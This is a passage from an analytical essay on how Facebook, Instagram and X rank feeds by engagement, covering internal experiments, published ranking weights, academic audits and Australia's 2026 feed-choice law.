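A simplified model shows what this does. Let *d* be the MSI points that one viewing of a post produces directly, and let *R* be the average number of further viewings it causes through reshares. If *d* and *R* stay the same along the chain and *R* is below 1, then

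total points from one viewing = *d* + *dR* + *dR*² + … = *d* / (1 − *R*)

Everything after the first *d* is the downstream part. Two invented posts can change places because of it:

| | Direct points, *d* | Further viewings, *R* | Points including the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a friend's new baby | 2.0 | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| Accusation against a politician | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

The photo produces more interaction from the person who sees it, but the accusation produces more in total when the rest of the chain is included. For the most contagious posts, a small increase in *R* adds a lot of interaction. When *R* goes from 0.8 to 0.9, the total doubles from 5*d* to 10*d*.

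There can be good reasons for such a term. For example, an appeal to find a missing child should probably rank above a joke, even for someone who will only pass the appeal on. But the term places a post in one person's feed partly because of what strangers will do with it later, which may be unrelated to what that person wants to see.

Facebook's researchers objected mainly to the kind of posts that spread this way, writing in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019 one data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. He argued that harmful posts often went viral before the company could catch them.

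The integrity team then tested reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts, and found that less false content spread. Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Hagey and Horwitz don't report the size of the reduction or the effect on engagement, so it's hard to tell how much engagement the company had to give up.

The change also depended on a model recognising that a post was about politics or health. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook note, said that this model missed many such posts in countries at risk of violence. Staff therefore planned to test removing the downstream term for all content in most of those countries. A second test group would get limits on fast-moving reshares, and a third would get limits on posts that had passed through at least two reshares. The three test groups and the control group would each contain about 1% of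 users, and the test would run for a month.

The team intended to judge the results on inflammatory content and misinformation, but also on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". A session is one occasion when a user opens Facebook. Including MSI made the test an odd one, because the proxy that the researchers were questioning was also one of the standards for deciding whether to keep it. A policy that stops optimising for some of the MSI along the chain will usually produce less MSI, even if the lost interactions were arguments over a false rumour.

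The same standard came up when Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented the broader change to Zuckerberg. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This is her account rather than a transcript, but she wrote it at the time for colleagues who had to act on it. The word "material" leaves room for a small loss, though she didn't record how small.

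In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said the company had concluded that the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics such as politics. The integrity team had been making a similar argument.

### The "bad for the world" experiment

The best documented launch decision dates from November 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a series of experiments that staff called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability.

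Facebook first asked users whether particular posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that had reached many people. The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and tested a candidate policy that moved those posts down in the feed.

| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Posts moved down | Smaller set | Larger set |
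| Strength of the demotion | Stronger | Weaker |
| Objectionable posts in feeds | Fewer | More than under the first candidate |
| Sessions | Fell | No reduction |
| Decision | Team tried another approach | Facebook approved it |

In their summary of the first test, staff wrote, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." The second candidate also left time spent unchanged.

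Roose and colleagues give no figures for any of these effects, and the size of the drop in sessions matters. If people opened Facebook 5% less often, the company might reasonably worry that it had made the product worse, but only a very large test would have detected a drop of 0.05%. "No reduction" in the second test could mean no effect or one too small to detect.

The survey question isn't a perfect measure of society's interest either. A user might call an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world because the massacre was bad. But users were at least judging the posts' value, which a count of sessions doesn't measure.

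Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changes News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who spoke to the Times had no authority over decisions. Neither point contradicts the staff summary, because the summary concerned sessions rather than time, and the team could have had other reasons for the second approach. The summary shows that the drop in sessions led the team to look for a weaker policy. The broader view that Facebook put growth ahead of the world's good is some employees' interpretation.

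### Engagement as a floor

The two candidates can be seen as attempts to reduce bad posts as much as possible without letting sessions fall below their level under the deployed policy. Unlike a value model, this strict floor allows no trade-offs, so a candidate that removed every bad post would still fail if people opened the app slightly less often.

The floor also moves. If *E*₀ is the number of sessions under the original policy, *E*₁ the number after the first launch and so on, the rule guarantees that

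*E*₀ ≤ *E*₁ ≤ *E*₂ ≤ …

as long as the tests are accurate and other conditions stay the same. Nothing comparable holds for harmful posts unless the company sets a limit on those too.

Suppose three launches each add 0.1 sessions per week and raise the share of harmful posts by 0.2 percentage points. A safety team then proposes a change that would lower that share by 1 percentage point but reduce sessions by 0.2 per week.

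| Invented results | Sessions per week | Share of harmful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 20.0 | 5.0% |
| After the three launches | 20.3 | 5.6% |
| With the safety change as well | 20.1 | 4.6% |

The safety change fails because 20.1 is below 20.3, yet the policy it would produce is better than the original on both measures. If the company had tested all four changes as a single package against the original policy, the package would have passed. So whether a change passes can depend on the order in which teams propose their changes, which is a poor reason to show users more harmful posts.

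This kind of floor is whatever engagement the deployed policy would achieve under present conditions, so total engagement can still fall if competitors, fashion or a scandal reduce it under every policy. The 2018 change only slowed the decline in comments. The floor can also drift down if the company tolerates a small loss at each launch, though harm can drift further because the company measures it less precisely.

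As with YouTube's viewership, there is also a good argument for a floor on sessions. A safety team can be wrong about what users value, and a company that ignored every fall in sessions might demote posts people cared about and never discover the mistake.

Facebook and its sister platform Instagram sometimes accepted losses, as with the 2018 change. Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on other people's posts, reduced engagement and revenue in tests but made likes less important to teenagers and improved their well-being. The Shorenstein Center recounts that the company launched it on Instagram, partly in response to approval from policymakers and the press, but dropped it on Facebook. The internal documents also mention the benefit to the company's reputation, so the launch may have served that interest at the expense of the company's usual metrics.

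A third exception came just after the US election in November 2020, when Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers. This made large mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the change, though nobody knew how it would affect time spent on Facebook. Guy Rosen, who ran the integrity division, said Facebook had always meant the change to be temporary.

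Launches depended on more than engagement. A Facebook employee wrote in an internal memo that Public Policy staff usually reviewed significant ranking changes. Two people told Roose and colleagues that policy staff had limited a tool for demoting posts that attract hateful comments, because it would mostly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen disputed this, saying that the tool could punish publishers unfairly for their followers' comments and that neither politics nor lost usage had led the company to shelve it.

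In Platformer, a former integrity worker warned that the leaked posts are easy to misread for anyone who doesn't know how Facebook's employees wrote to each other. Even a staff post that reliably records a test result can be a poor guide to why an executive made a decision.

### Reels and the 2026 allegations

In March 2026 the BBC published accounts from more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders at Meta and TikTok. The BBC's article, which MyJoyOnline republished, includes an internal Meta study of Reels, the short-video service that Instagram launched in 2020 to compete with TikTok. The study found that Reels had a 75% higher prevalence of bullying and harassment in comments, 19% more hate speech, and 7% more violence and incitement than posts in the main Instagram feed.

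These are relative figures. If 20 in every 10,000 comments in the main feed contained bullying, 35 in every 10,000 would on Reels. Meta also didn't assign people at random to Reels or the main feed, as it would have in an A/B test. Reels may have attracted different users, or brought more strangers into the same comment section, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference came from ranking.

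The launch of Reels shows a problem with relying on the deployed policy as a baseline. Reels was new, so it had no earlier version to outperform. Meta could have used the three harm rates in the main feed as guardrails, and Reels would have failed on all of them. Once Reels was running, its higher rates became the baseline for later tests.

Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta who gave the study to the BBC, said that Reels launched without sufficient safeguards. He said that safety staff needed the Reels teams' agreement to launch a protective feature, and that those teams had an incentive to refuse because toxic content got more engagement. He has first-hand knowledge of the approval process but is inferring the teams' motives, though his inference fits the earlier documents.

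Another internal study that Motyl shared describes a more basic measurement mistake. According to the study, when people react strongly to content that outrages them, "our algorithms presume that users like that content". Facebook also confused arousal with approval when it gave the angry face five points.

A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, said that management told his team to allow more "borderline" content, meaning posts that are harmful but legal, and explained that the stock price was down. He attributed the decision to a senior vice-president who, he believed, reported directly to Zuckerberg. The BBC cites no document recording the instruction, so the claim rests on his memory. OECD's *Whistleblowers Expose Meta and TikTok's AI Algorithms Amplifying Harmful Content* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, nevertheless presents as fact that the companies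 deliberately weakened moderation.

Meta denied the claims. "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong," it said. It also pointed to its investments in safety and to accounts for teenagers with built-in protections. In this reply, Meta addressed Tim's allegation about intent but didn't dispute the comparison of comments on Reels with those in the main feed, which could be accurate even if nobody at Meta wanted the result.

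### Was time spent a goal?

Zuckerberg has denied before Congress that Facebook ever aimed to increase the time people spend on it. Cameron and colleagues find this hard to believe, because Meta warns investors in its financial disclosures that lower engagement could seriously harm revenue. The warning shows that Meta has an interest in engagement, but it isn't evidence that managers gave teams a target for time spent.

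Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified as an expert before a New Mexico court, focused on MSI instead. MLex's *For Meta, ‘meaningful' interactions linked to engagement, expert tells N.M. court* reports his view that Meta used the term to track engagement and misled users by doing so. The points system supports the claim about tracking engagement, since MSI was a weighted count of likes, comments, reshares and similar actions. It is harder to judge whether the name misled people, because Zuckerberg had warned publicly that some measures of engagement would fall and the company had consulted users about the weights.

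The 2018 launch partly supports Zuckerberg's denial, because Facebook adopted a policy that reduced time spent. But he made MSI a condition for later launches, and executives monitored sessions closely. A company can accept less time spent and still refuse to launch changes that make people comment less or return less often.

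## Twitter and X: a published ranking formula and what audits found

Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, has published much of its ranking code, so outsiders didn't have to rely on a leak as they did with Facebook. The code shows that the company has given a predicted reply many times the weight of a predicted like. Whether this serves users depends on whether people mostly reply to posts they value, and research on Twitter and X has produced conflicting results.

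### Value as a hidden variable

In 2021, Milli and colleagues proposed replacing Twitter's hand-set weights with an estimate of value, using a method from the social sciences. Social scientists can't observe "quality of life" directly, so they treat it as a hidden (latent) variable and infer it from things they can observe. In the Twitter model, the hidden variable is 1 if the user values a tweet and 0 otherwise, and the observations include clicks, likes and replies.

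Behaviour alone can't identify the hidden variable behind it. People who click and reply a lot might value the tweets, or they might just be bored. The method therefore needs an anchor, a behaviour whose relation to value the researchers are willing to assume. They use "See less often", assuming that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. Likes are less suitable because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

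The team tested the method on three days of notifications, such as an alert that several people had liked a tweet, rather than on the main timeline. They drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of which behaviours depend on which others, in which value influences every behaviour except whether the user looks at the notifications tab. A user must open or click a notification before replying to the tweet, and is more likely to press "See less often" after opening or clicking it.

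To estimate the model, the researchers used two kinds of logs, one of notifications that Twitter had sent at random and one of notifications that its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. The random logs then show how people treat notifications they don't value. Because only unvalued notifications can receive a "See less often", the share of replies that went to unvalued notifications is

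P(not valued | reply) = (rate of "See less often" after a reply) / (rate of "See less often" on unvalued notifications)

where both rates refer to notifications that the user opened.

Suppose users open 10% of random notifications. Half of all notifications are unvalued in the model, so unvalued notifications that users open make up 5% of the total. If users open and then dismiss 0.1% of all notifications, the dismissal rate for unvalued ones is 0.1/5, or 2%. If users dismiss only 0.14% of the notifications they replied to, then 0.14/2, or 7%, of those were unvalued, and the model gives a reply a 93% chance of indicating value. These figures are invented, but the result is close to the one that Milli and colleagues obtained:

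| Behaviour | Probability of value, final model | Same, without the link from opening or clicking to "See less often" |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.652 | 0.316 |
| Watching a video | 0.772 | 0.254 |
| Lingering over 6 seconds | 0.802 | 0.264 |
| Reply | 0.932 | 0.570 |
| Lingering over 12 seconds | 0.948 | 0.245 |
| Like | 0.949 | 0.672 |
| Retweet | 0.956 | 0.720 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.991 | 0.296 |
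| Quoting the tweet | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probability before seeing any behaviour is 0.5, so in the final model all of these behaviours are evidence of value. A reply is slightly weaker evidence than a like, and lingering for more than 20 seconds is stronger evidence than either.

The model can also account for combinations that a weighted sum would miss. When someone spends a long time in the app after opening a notification, the probability of value is 0.906 if they opened it from their phone's home screen, but only 0.641 if they were already in the app, since they may have stayed for something else.

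The last column is a reason for caution, because in that version of the model, lingering for more than 20 seconds lowers the estimated probability that the user values the tweet. The researchers noticed that most behaviours seemed to count against value, and found that people often click or open a notification to see what it is before they dismiss it. Adding this link to the network is sensible, but it moved one estimate from 0.296 to 0.991. The researchers then judged the final model partly by whether its results matched their expectations, which is weak support because those expectations had helped them choose the model. They say that validating the measure would take more work, such as checking whether it predicts users' survey answers.

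The anchor is also unreliable when people engage out of anger. The formula assumes that replying has no effect of its own on whether someone presses "See less often". But a person who answers an insulting tweet may not press it because he wants to see how the argument goes, and the model then treats his reply as strong evidence of value. The perfect score for quoting probably has a similar explanation. The formula gives exactly 1 if nobody who quoted a tweet also pressed "See less often" on it, even if many of them quoted it to mock it.

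### The published weights

X's ranking formula relies on its designers' judgment instead of an anchor. Twitter released its code in March 2023, but *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted that key parameters, lists of inputs and model weights were missing or obscured. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the most useful numbers in a readme file. If the file was accurate, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 54 likes.

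Twitter soon replaced those numbers. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for certain clicks on a profile and 13.5 for a reply, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* adds two more weights from the 2023 system, about −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. The +75 weight rewards posts that start an exchange between author and reader, whether friendly or hostile.

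By August 2026 the weight on a reply had fallen to 5, while the weight on a like was still 0.5. Two hypothetical posts show how these changes could affect a feed. The first is a holiday photo with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply. The second is a provocative post with a 2% chance of a like and a 0.3% chance of a reply.

| Weight on a reply | Holiday photo | Provocation | Ranked first |
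|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (first published in 2023) | 0.052 | 0.091 | Provocation |
| 13.5 (revised in 2023) | 0.039 | 0.051 | Provocation |
| 5 (August 2026) | 0.030 | 0.025 | Holiday photo |

The example leaves out every other behaviour, and the 2026 system uses a new prediction model, so the same weight may now have a slightly different effect.

Published weights can also go out of date quickly. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a third-party reading of the 2023 code, the main code contains only placeholders of 0.0 for the weights, and the company can set each one anywhere between −10,000 and 10,000 without releasing new code. The readme therefore gives the weights only at one point in time, and outsiders can't tell from the code how long they stayed in use.

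### What the 2026 release added and left out

In January 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish the code that recommends ordinary posts and ads within seven days, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes on the changes. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* dates the first release to 20 January. X (2026) describes the code in a readme updated on 15 May.

| | 2023 release | Release as of May 2026 |
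|---|---|---|
| What predicts behaviour | A neural network with hundreds of inputs designed by engineers | A transformer, the type of network behind language models, that reads the user's past engagement |
| Predicted behaviours | 10 | 15 |
| How predictions become a score | Weighted sum | Weighted sum |
| Values of the weights | In a separate readme | Not in the readme (weights appear in the August code) |
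| Trained model | Missing or obscured | A small demonstration version |

The fifteen predictions include four negative ones (not interested, block, mute and report) and "dwell", the time a user spends on a post. The transformer scores each post without access to the others under consideration, so the score doesn't depend on them.

X says in the readme that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". This changes how the system makes its predictions, but people still choose the weights. The new system is also harder to inspect in one respect. Outsiders could read the old system's list of hand-designed inputs, but the transformer computes relevance using millions of learned parameters. X has released only a small two-layer model, which anyone can run end to end but which won't reproduce a real user's feed.

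Even complete code would show only how the system scores posts, so researchers have to look at real feeds to find out which posts people see.

### An audit of 806 timelines

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed in February 2023, just before the first code release. The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and hid them while saving them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed.

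Each participant then saw all their tweets, about twenty in total, in random order and without knowing which timeline a tweet came from. They rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the side the participant opposed, or the out-group in the study's terms. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like this one on Twitter.

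Each participant rated both timelines, which removes differences between people from the comparison. The researchers randomised the order of the tweets but didn't assign people to different feeds, so the study wasn't an A/B test. Its design can't show how using one feed for weeks would affect people.

| Outcome | Engagement timeline compared with chronological, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
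| Author's anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the reader's out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the engagement timeline was angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one. The overall gain in stated preference was 0.06, which would place the average engagement-timeline tweet above only 52% of chronological ones. GPT-4 also rated the tweets' emotion and hostility, with broadly similar results.

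Participants in the audit slightly preferred the engagement timeline across all tweets, although the audit is often cited as proof that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want. They did, however, like its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. Engagement ranking had a clearer advantage in Twitter's own A/B tests, where people spent more time on the platform with it than with a chronological timeline. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the engagement timeline would leave readers happier and less angry, on the theory that contented users come back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

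Part of the difference may come from whose tweets people saw rather than the order of the tweets. The chronological timeline contained only tweets from accounts that people followed, while Twitter's ranking also included tweets from accounts they didn't follow, so the audit measures the combined effect of adding those tweets and favouring engagement. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

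### Ranking by what people say they want

The researchers also tested a simple alternative to the engagement timeline. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and built a new timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement timeline, and it made readers happier.

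But it reduced partisan tweets almost entirely by showing fewer from the reader's out-group. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while the share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Removing only the insults that readers dislike may count as a success if the true objective is the user's, but it is a doubtful improvement if the objective is society's.

The scores could take only a few values, so many tweets tied, and the researchers broke the ties at random. They also tried breaking ties in favor of the less hostile tweet. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own political side, so that side effect isn't inevitable.

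The test favoured stated preferences by using people's actual answers, which a platform would have to predict for almost every post. It also put them at a disadvantage, because only about twenty tweets were available to rank, and Twitter had selected half of those for engagement. People might welcome civil posts from political opponents if the pool contained any.

Whether a company would launch such a policy depends partly on its effect on engagement. The audit cites a later experiment on Twitter by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, in which ranking very hostile posts lower didn't reduce how much people liked and shared. That is encouraging, though likes and shares don't measure time spent on the platform.

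The audit covers only one moment, and it is unclear how long the effects it measured on readers last. Meta's chronological-feed experiments, for instance, found no significant effect on hostility between parties. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did assign people to feeds on X, without the company's help. As Nature Asia summarises the experiment, 4,965 active American users spent about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Those who got the algorithmic feed engaged more, adopted more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people's views or who they followed.

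A plausible reason for this asymmetry is that people keep following accounts they added while the algorithm was on, and those accounts then fill their chronological feed. The Milli audit also warns that its own comparison with a chronological feed may understate the effect of engagement ranking if the ranking has already influenced whom people follow.

### Do the amplified posts match users' values?

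*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, *PNAS*, August 2026) examined only posts from accounts that people already followed, which reduced the problem of posts from strangers. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users installed a browser extension that recorded their algorithmic For You feed and their Following feed. The researchers set quotas for ethnicity, gender and party so that the sample would resemble the US population.

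Each participant filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which distinguishes 19 values such as caring, tradition and societal security. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in For You.

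X tended to promote posts that expressed tradition, societal security and conformity to rules, and to demote those that expressed caring, dependability or concern for nature. The study used the Spearman rank correlation to compare this with what people said they cared about. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Overall | Democrats | Republicans |
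|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.302 | no difference by party | no difference by party |
| Values that For You amplified | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values that users thought it amplified | not given | 0.031 | 0.162 |

So people followed accounts that roughly shared their values, and X then selected the posts that fit those values less well. The correlation is weak, and close to zero for Republicans. In a replication, it was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037), so the result for Democrats is more reliable.

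The paper's explanation centres on replies. Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was only 0.056 among Republicans and −0.070 among Democrats. If Democrats often reply to posts they disagree with, and X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, the system will learn to show them more such posts, which will draw more replies.

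Epstein and colleagues say that this loop still needs a causal test, and the evidence for it is limited. The study recorded 961 events with value labels, from 149 participants. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement events. If the same percentage applies to the labeled events, the finding about replies is based on about 65 of them.

Users may want to read posts that conflict with their values. Someone who ranks caring first may still want to read about border security a few weeks before a presidential election. This may partly explain why the 2023 audit found a slight overall preference for the engagement timeline, while this study found a negative correlation. The audit's participants judged particular tweets, including jokes and sports news, while this study's participants described their principles. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*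 presents the study's correlations, which concern values, as a finding about posts that provoke anger.

The results are also hard to reconcile with the 2021 model, in which a reply was almost as good a sign of value as a like. One study used notifications and the other used posts in a feed, and Twitter changed a great deal in between. But the older model's only evidence of disapproval was people pressing "See less often". If people who disapprove of a post argue in the replies instead, the model would miss the replies that seem to cause the trouble on X.

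### A boost for friends' posts

Nikita Bier, whom Engadget describes as X's former head of product, responded in a post on X on 18 August 2026, the day after the paper appeared. Engadget quotes him as writing that the finding "is no longer true". Bier said X already knew that angry replies led people to see more of the same content, and that the reply predictor was the largest contributor. He said the company had therefore multiplied that predictor by 15 for friends' posts in July, and claimed that this had reduced such content by roughly 90%.

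With the August weight of 5 on a reply, a friend's post with a 1% chance of a reply would have earned 0.05 points from the reply term before the boost, and a stranger's provocation with a 4% chance would have earned 0.20. After the boost, the friend's post earns 0.75. The change is a little like the multipliers in Facebook's points system, which also depended on how close two people were. Both distinguish replies by who wrote the post, so an angry reply to a friend still gets the full bonus.

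Bier's account supports the paper's explanation, because he has access to internal data and admits a fault in the deployed policy. His claim that X has fixed the problem is harder to assess. Engadget cites no independent check, and X hadn't formally responded to the study. The Engadget writer's own feed seemed no better, but one person's feed is weak evidence. The study's data are from 2024, so they can't settle the matter either. Testing the claim would require recording For You feeds again and comparing them with the accounts people follow, as Epstein and colleagues did.

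### Reading time instead of replies

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* describes two further changes that Musk announced in October 2026: a ranking model that better predicts how long a user will look at a post, and a retrieval model that searches for posts the user is likely to read to the end. X hasn't disclosed whether all users have the new models, or how much influence the models have compared with likes and replies.

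X's May readme already lists reading time, or "dwell", among the predictions, and *What changed*, an anonymous reading of the code, also finds a separate term for it in the weighted sum. The retrieval model may matter more, because a post it leaves out never gets a score.

Reading time has advantages over replies. X can record it for every post someone views, including posts seen by the many people who rarely reply, so its prediction models have far more training data. It also gives no special bonus to posts that start an argument, and it can capture interest in posts that draw few replies, such as a careful explanation of a tax rule that may hold readers for a minute and leave them with nothing to add. In the 2021 notification model, lingering for more than 20 seconds was better evidence of value than a reply, although that result depended heavily on one link in the network.

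The disadvantage of using reading time is that reading is less deliberate than replying. The 2023 audit lists lingering among the passive behaviours that may reflect impulse more than considered preference. People may stare at a photograph of a car crash without wanting to see another one. A platform could in principle use the words in a reply to tell gratitude from anger, but reading time can be the same for both. Someone who writes a furious reply has usually read the post first, so a model that predicts reading time may still favour some of the posts that the friends' boost was supposed to push down.

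Ranking by time spent gives long posts an advantage even when people abandon them, as watch time does on YouTube, while measuring completion favours short posts. X uses time for ranking and completion for retrieval, which may avoid the worst of either bias, but the balance depends on weights it hasn't published.

Musk also posted a chart and claimed that the time people actively spend on X was growing exponentially. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently verified the figures or shown that the new models contributed. Even if Musk is right, more time on X is mainly evidence that the company benefits. Evidence that users benefit is missing, because Epstein and colleagues compared people's values with their likes, reposts and replies, but not with their reading time.

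## Using a chronological feed as the baseline: Meta's 2020 experiments and Australia's 2026 proposal

YouTube, Facebook and X mostly judged each new ranking policy against the one it would replace, which estimates only the effect of the latest change. Comparing the deployed policy with a chronological feed estimates the overall effect of ranking.

If *N* is the outcome under a chronological feed, and *R*₁, *R*₂, …, *R*ₙ are the outcomes under successive ranking policies, then

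*R*ₙ − *N* = (*R*₁ − *N*) + (*R*₂ − *R*₁) + … + (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁)

as long as other conditions stay the same. Launch tests estimate every term on the right except the first. A company that runs only launch tests could therefore improve its ranking at every step and still have a feed that serves users worse than no ranking would.

It could also lose an early advantage without noticing. In the earlier example, ten launches each lower satisfaction by 0.4 points, together taking it from 62% to 58%. If a chronological feed would satisfy 60% of users, ranking starts out two points better and ends up two points worse. The accumulated gap is easier to detect than any single loss. About 19,000 survey answers per group would narrow the interval to one point on either side, while narrowing it to 0.4 points would take six times as many.

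### The 2020 experiments

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, reports a test of this kind on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. The test was part of a larger collaboration between Meta researchers and independent academics. The team randomly assigned some consenting users to a feed with the newest posts first, while the rest kept the default ranking.

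People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both. On Facebook, they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs.

For society's objective, the chronological feed was better on one measure and worse on another. A plausible reason is that it removes both the value model, which favours posts that people will comment on and may include insults, and the parts of the system that push down sources the company considers unreliable. The experiment estimates the joint effect of engagement ranking and the corrections Facebook had added to it, so it can't show how either would perform alone.

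The experiment had little or no effect on political attitudes. Joshua Tucker of New York University, one of the researchers, said in Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* (2023) that three months of the experiment did not substantially change these attitudes, and that social media is only one of many influences. *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023), a commentary in *Nature*, concluded that the results show the limits of trying to reduce polarisation by changing feeds.

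That conclusion is reasonable for changes that last a few months and reach a few users, but Meta's experiment is weaker evidence about what ranking has done over the years. The participants had already used ranked feeds, and their friends, newspapers and politicians behaved as before. The 2023 experiment on X found a clear effect on political views only when users moved from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one, and Meta's experiment tested only the opposite switch.

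### An unusual ranking policy

The baseline in Meta's experiment is disputed because the experiment coincided with emergency measures Facebook took around the election, including the temporary boost for high-quality news publishers. Critics argue that these measures made the default ranking look better than it normally was.

The objection matters most for the finding on untrustworthy content. Suppose such content made up 3% of the chronological feed and 2% of the ranked feed, but would have made up 2.6% of the ranked feed without the emergency measures. The measured difference would then be 1 percentage point, when the usual difference was 0.4. If the usual ranked feed contained 3.2%, ranking would normally show people slightly more untrustworthy content than a chronological feed does, the opposite of the experimental result. Measures that removed posts would matter less, because they would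 affect both feeds.

Because users were randomly assigned, the comparison between the two feeds is still valid for those months, but the result may not apply to other periods. The same is true of the findings on attitudes, because if the ranking was temporarily tamer, removing it would have had less effect on them. The team could learn something by comparing the two groups before and after the measures began, although the election happened at about the same time and changed what people posted.

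### Australia's proposal

Australia may soon produce evidence on a larger scale. On 8 September 2026, the Prime Minister of Australia announced in the media release *My feed, My Way* that social media platforms would have to notify new and existing users and ask them to choose their default feed. People over 16 could choose personalised recommendations or a feed showing only the friends and creators they follow.

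The release leaves the default to the user and doesn't mention time order, so a platform might be able to comply by ranking posts from followed accounts by predicted engagement. Some coverage nevertheless described the proposal as a chronological feed, and *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) called it a switch to chronological defaults.

This affects what anyone could learn from the results. Let *A* be the outcome under a ranked feed with recommended posts, *B* the outcome under a ranked feed of followed accounts only, and *C* the outcome under a chronological feed of followed accounts. Then

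*A* − *C* = (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*)

where the first bracket is the effect of adding recommended posts and the second is the effect of the order. If Australian platforms offer *B*, the results will say nothing about the order.

The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) defined a recommender feature as one that selects material using any information the service associates with a user's account. Read literally, this definition also covers a chronological feed of followed accounts, because the list of accounts a user follows is information associated with their account. The draft let the minister decide which "user empowerment tools" each service must offer.

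The Australian Government took comments on the draft until 22 September. The Straits Times' *Australia says it won’t let big tech have ‘unfettered’ access to kids* reports that the communications minister, Anika Wells, introduced the bill to Parliament on 15 October, after removing a clause that would have let ministers define harmful content. According to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026), the bill passed the Senate only after the governing Labor party agreed with the Greens to let users sue platforms directly.

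Both houses approved the final version on 25 November, the Senate by 36 votes to 23 and the House of Representatives by 97 to 43 (Biometric Update, *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*, 2026). The maximum fine is A$109 million or 5% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

The choice of feed is not yet in force. Diario Popular's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a las plataformas digitales* (2026) reports that the law still needed Royal Assent, the last formal step, and would take effect twelve months after that, probably in December 2027. The government plans to introduce "My Feed, My Way" through regulations, which will have to specify whether the alternative feed must be chronological.

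Another part of the law keeps the deployed policy as a baseline. Platforms must assess the risks of their service every year and before making important changes. Before a change, they must assess the risks it would add to the existing service, much as in a launch test. The annual assessment covers the whole service, so it could in principle reveal harm that built up over many small changes.

### How many people will switch

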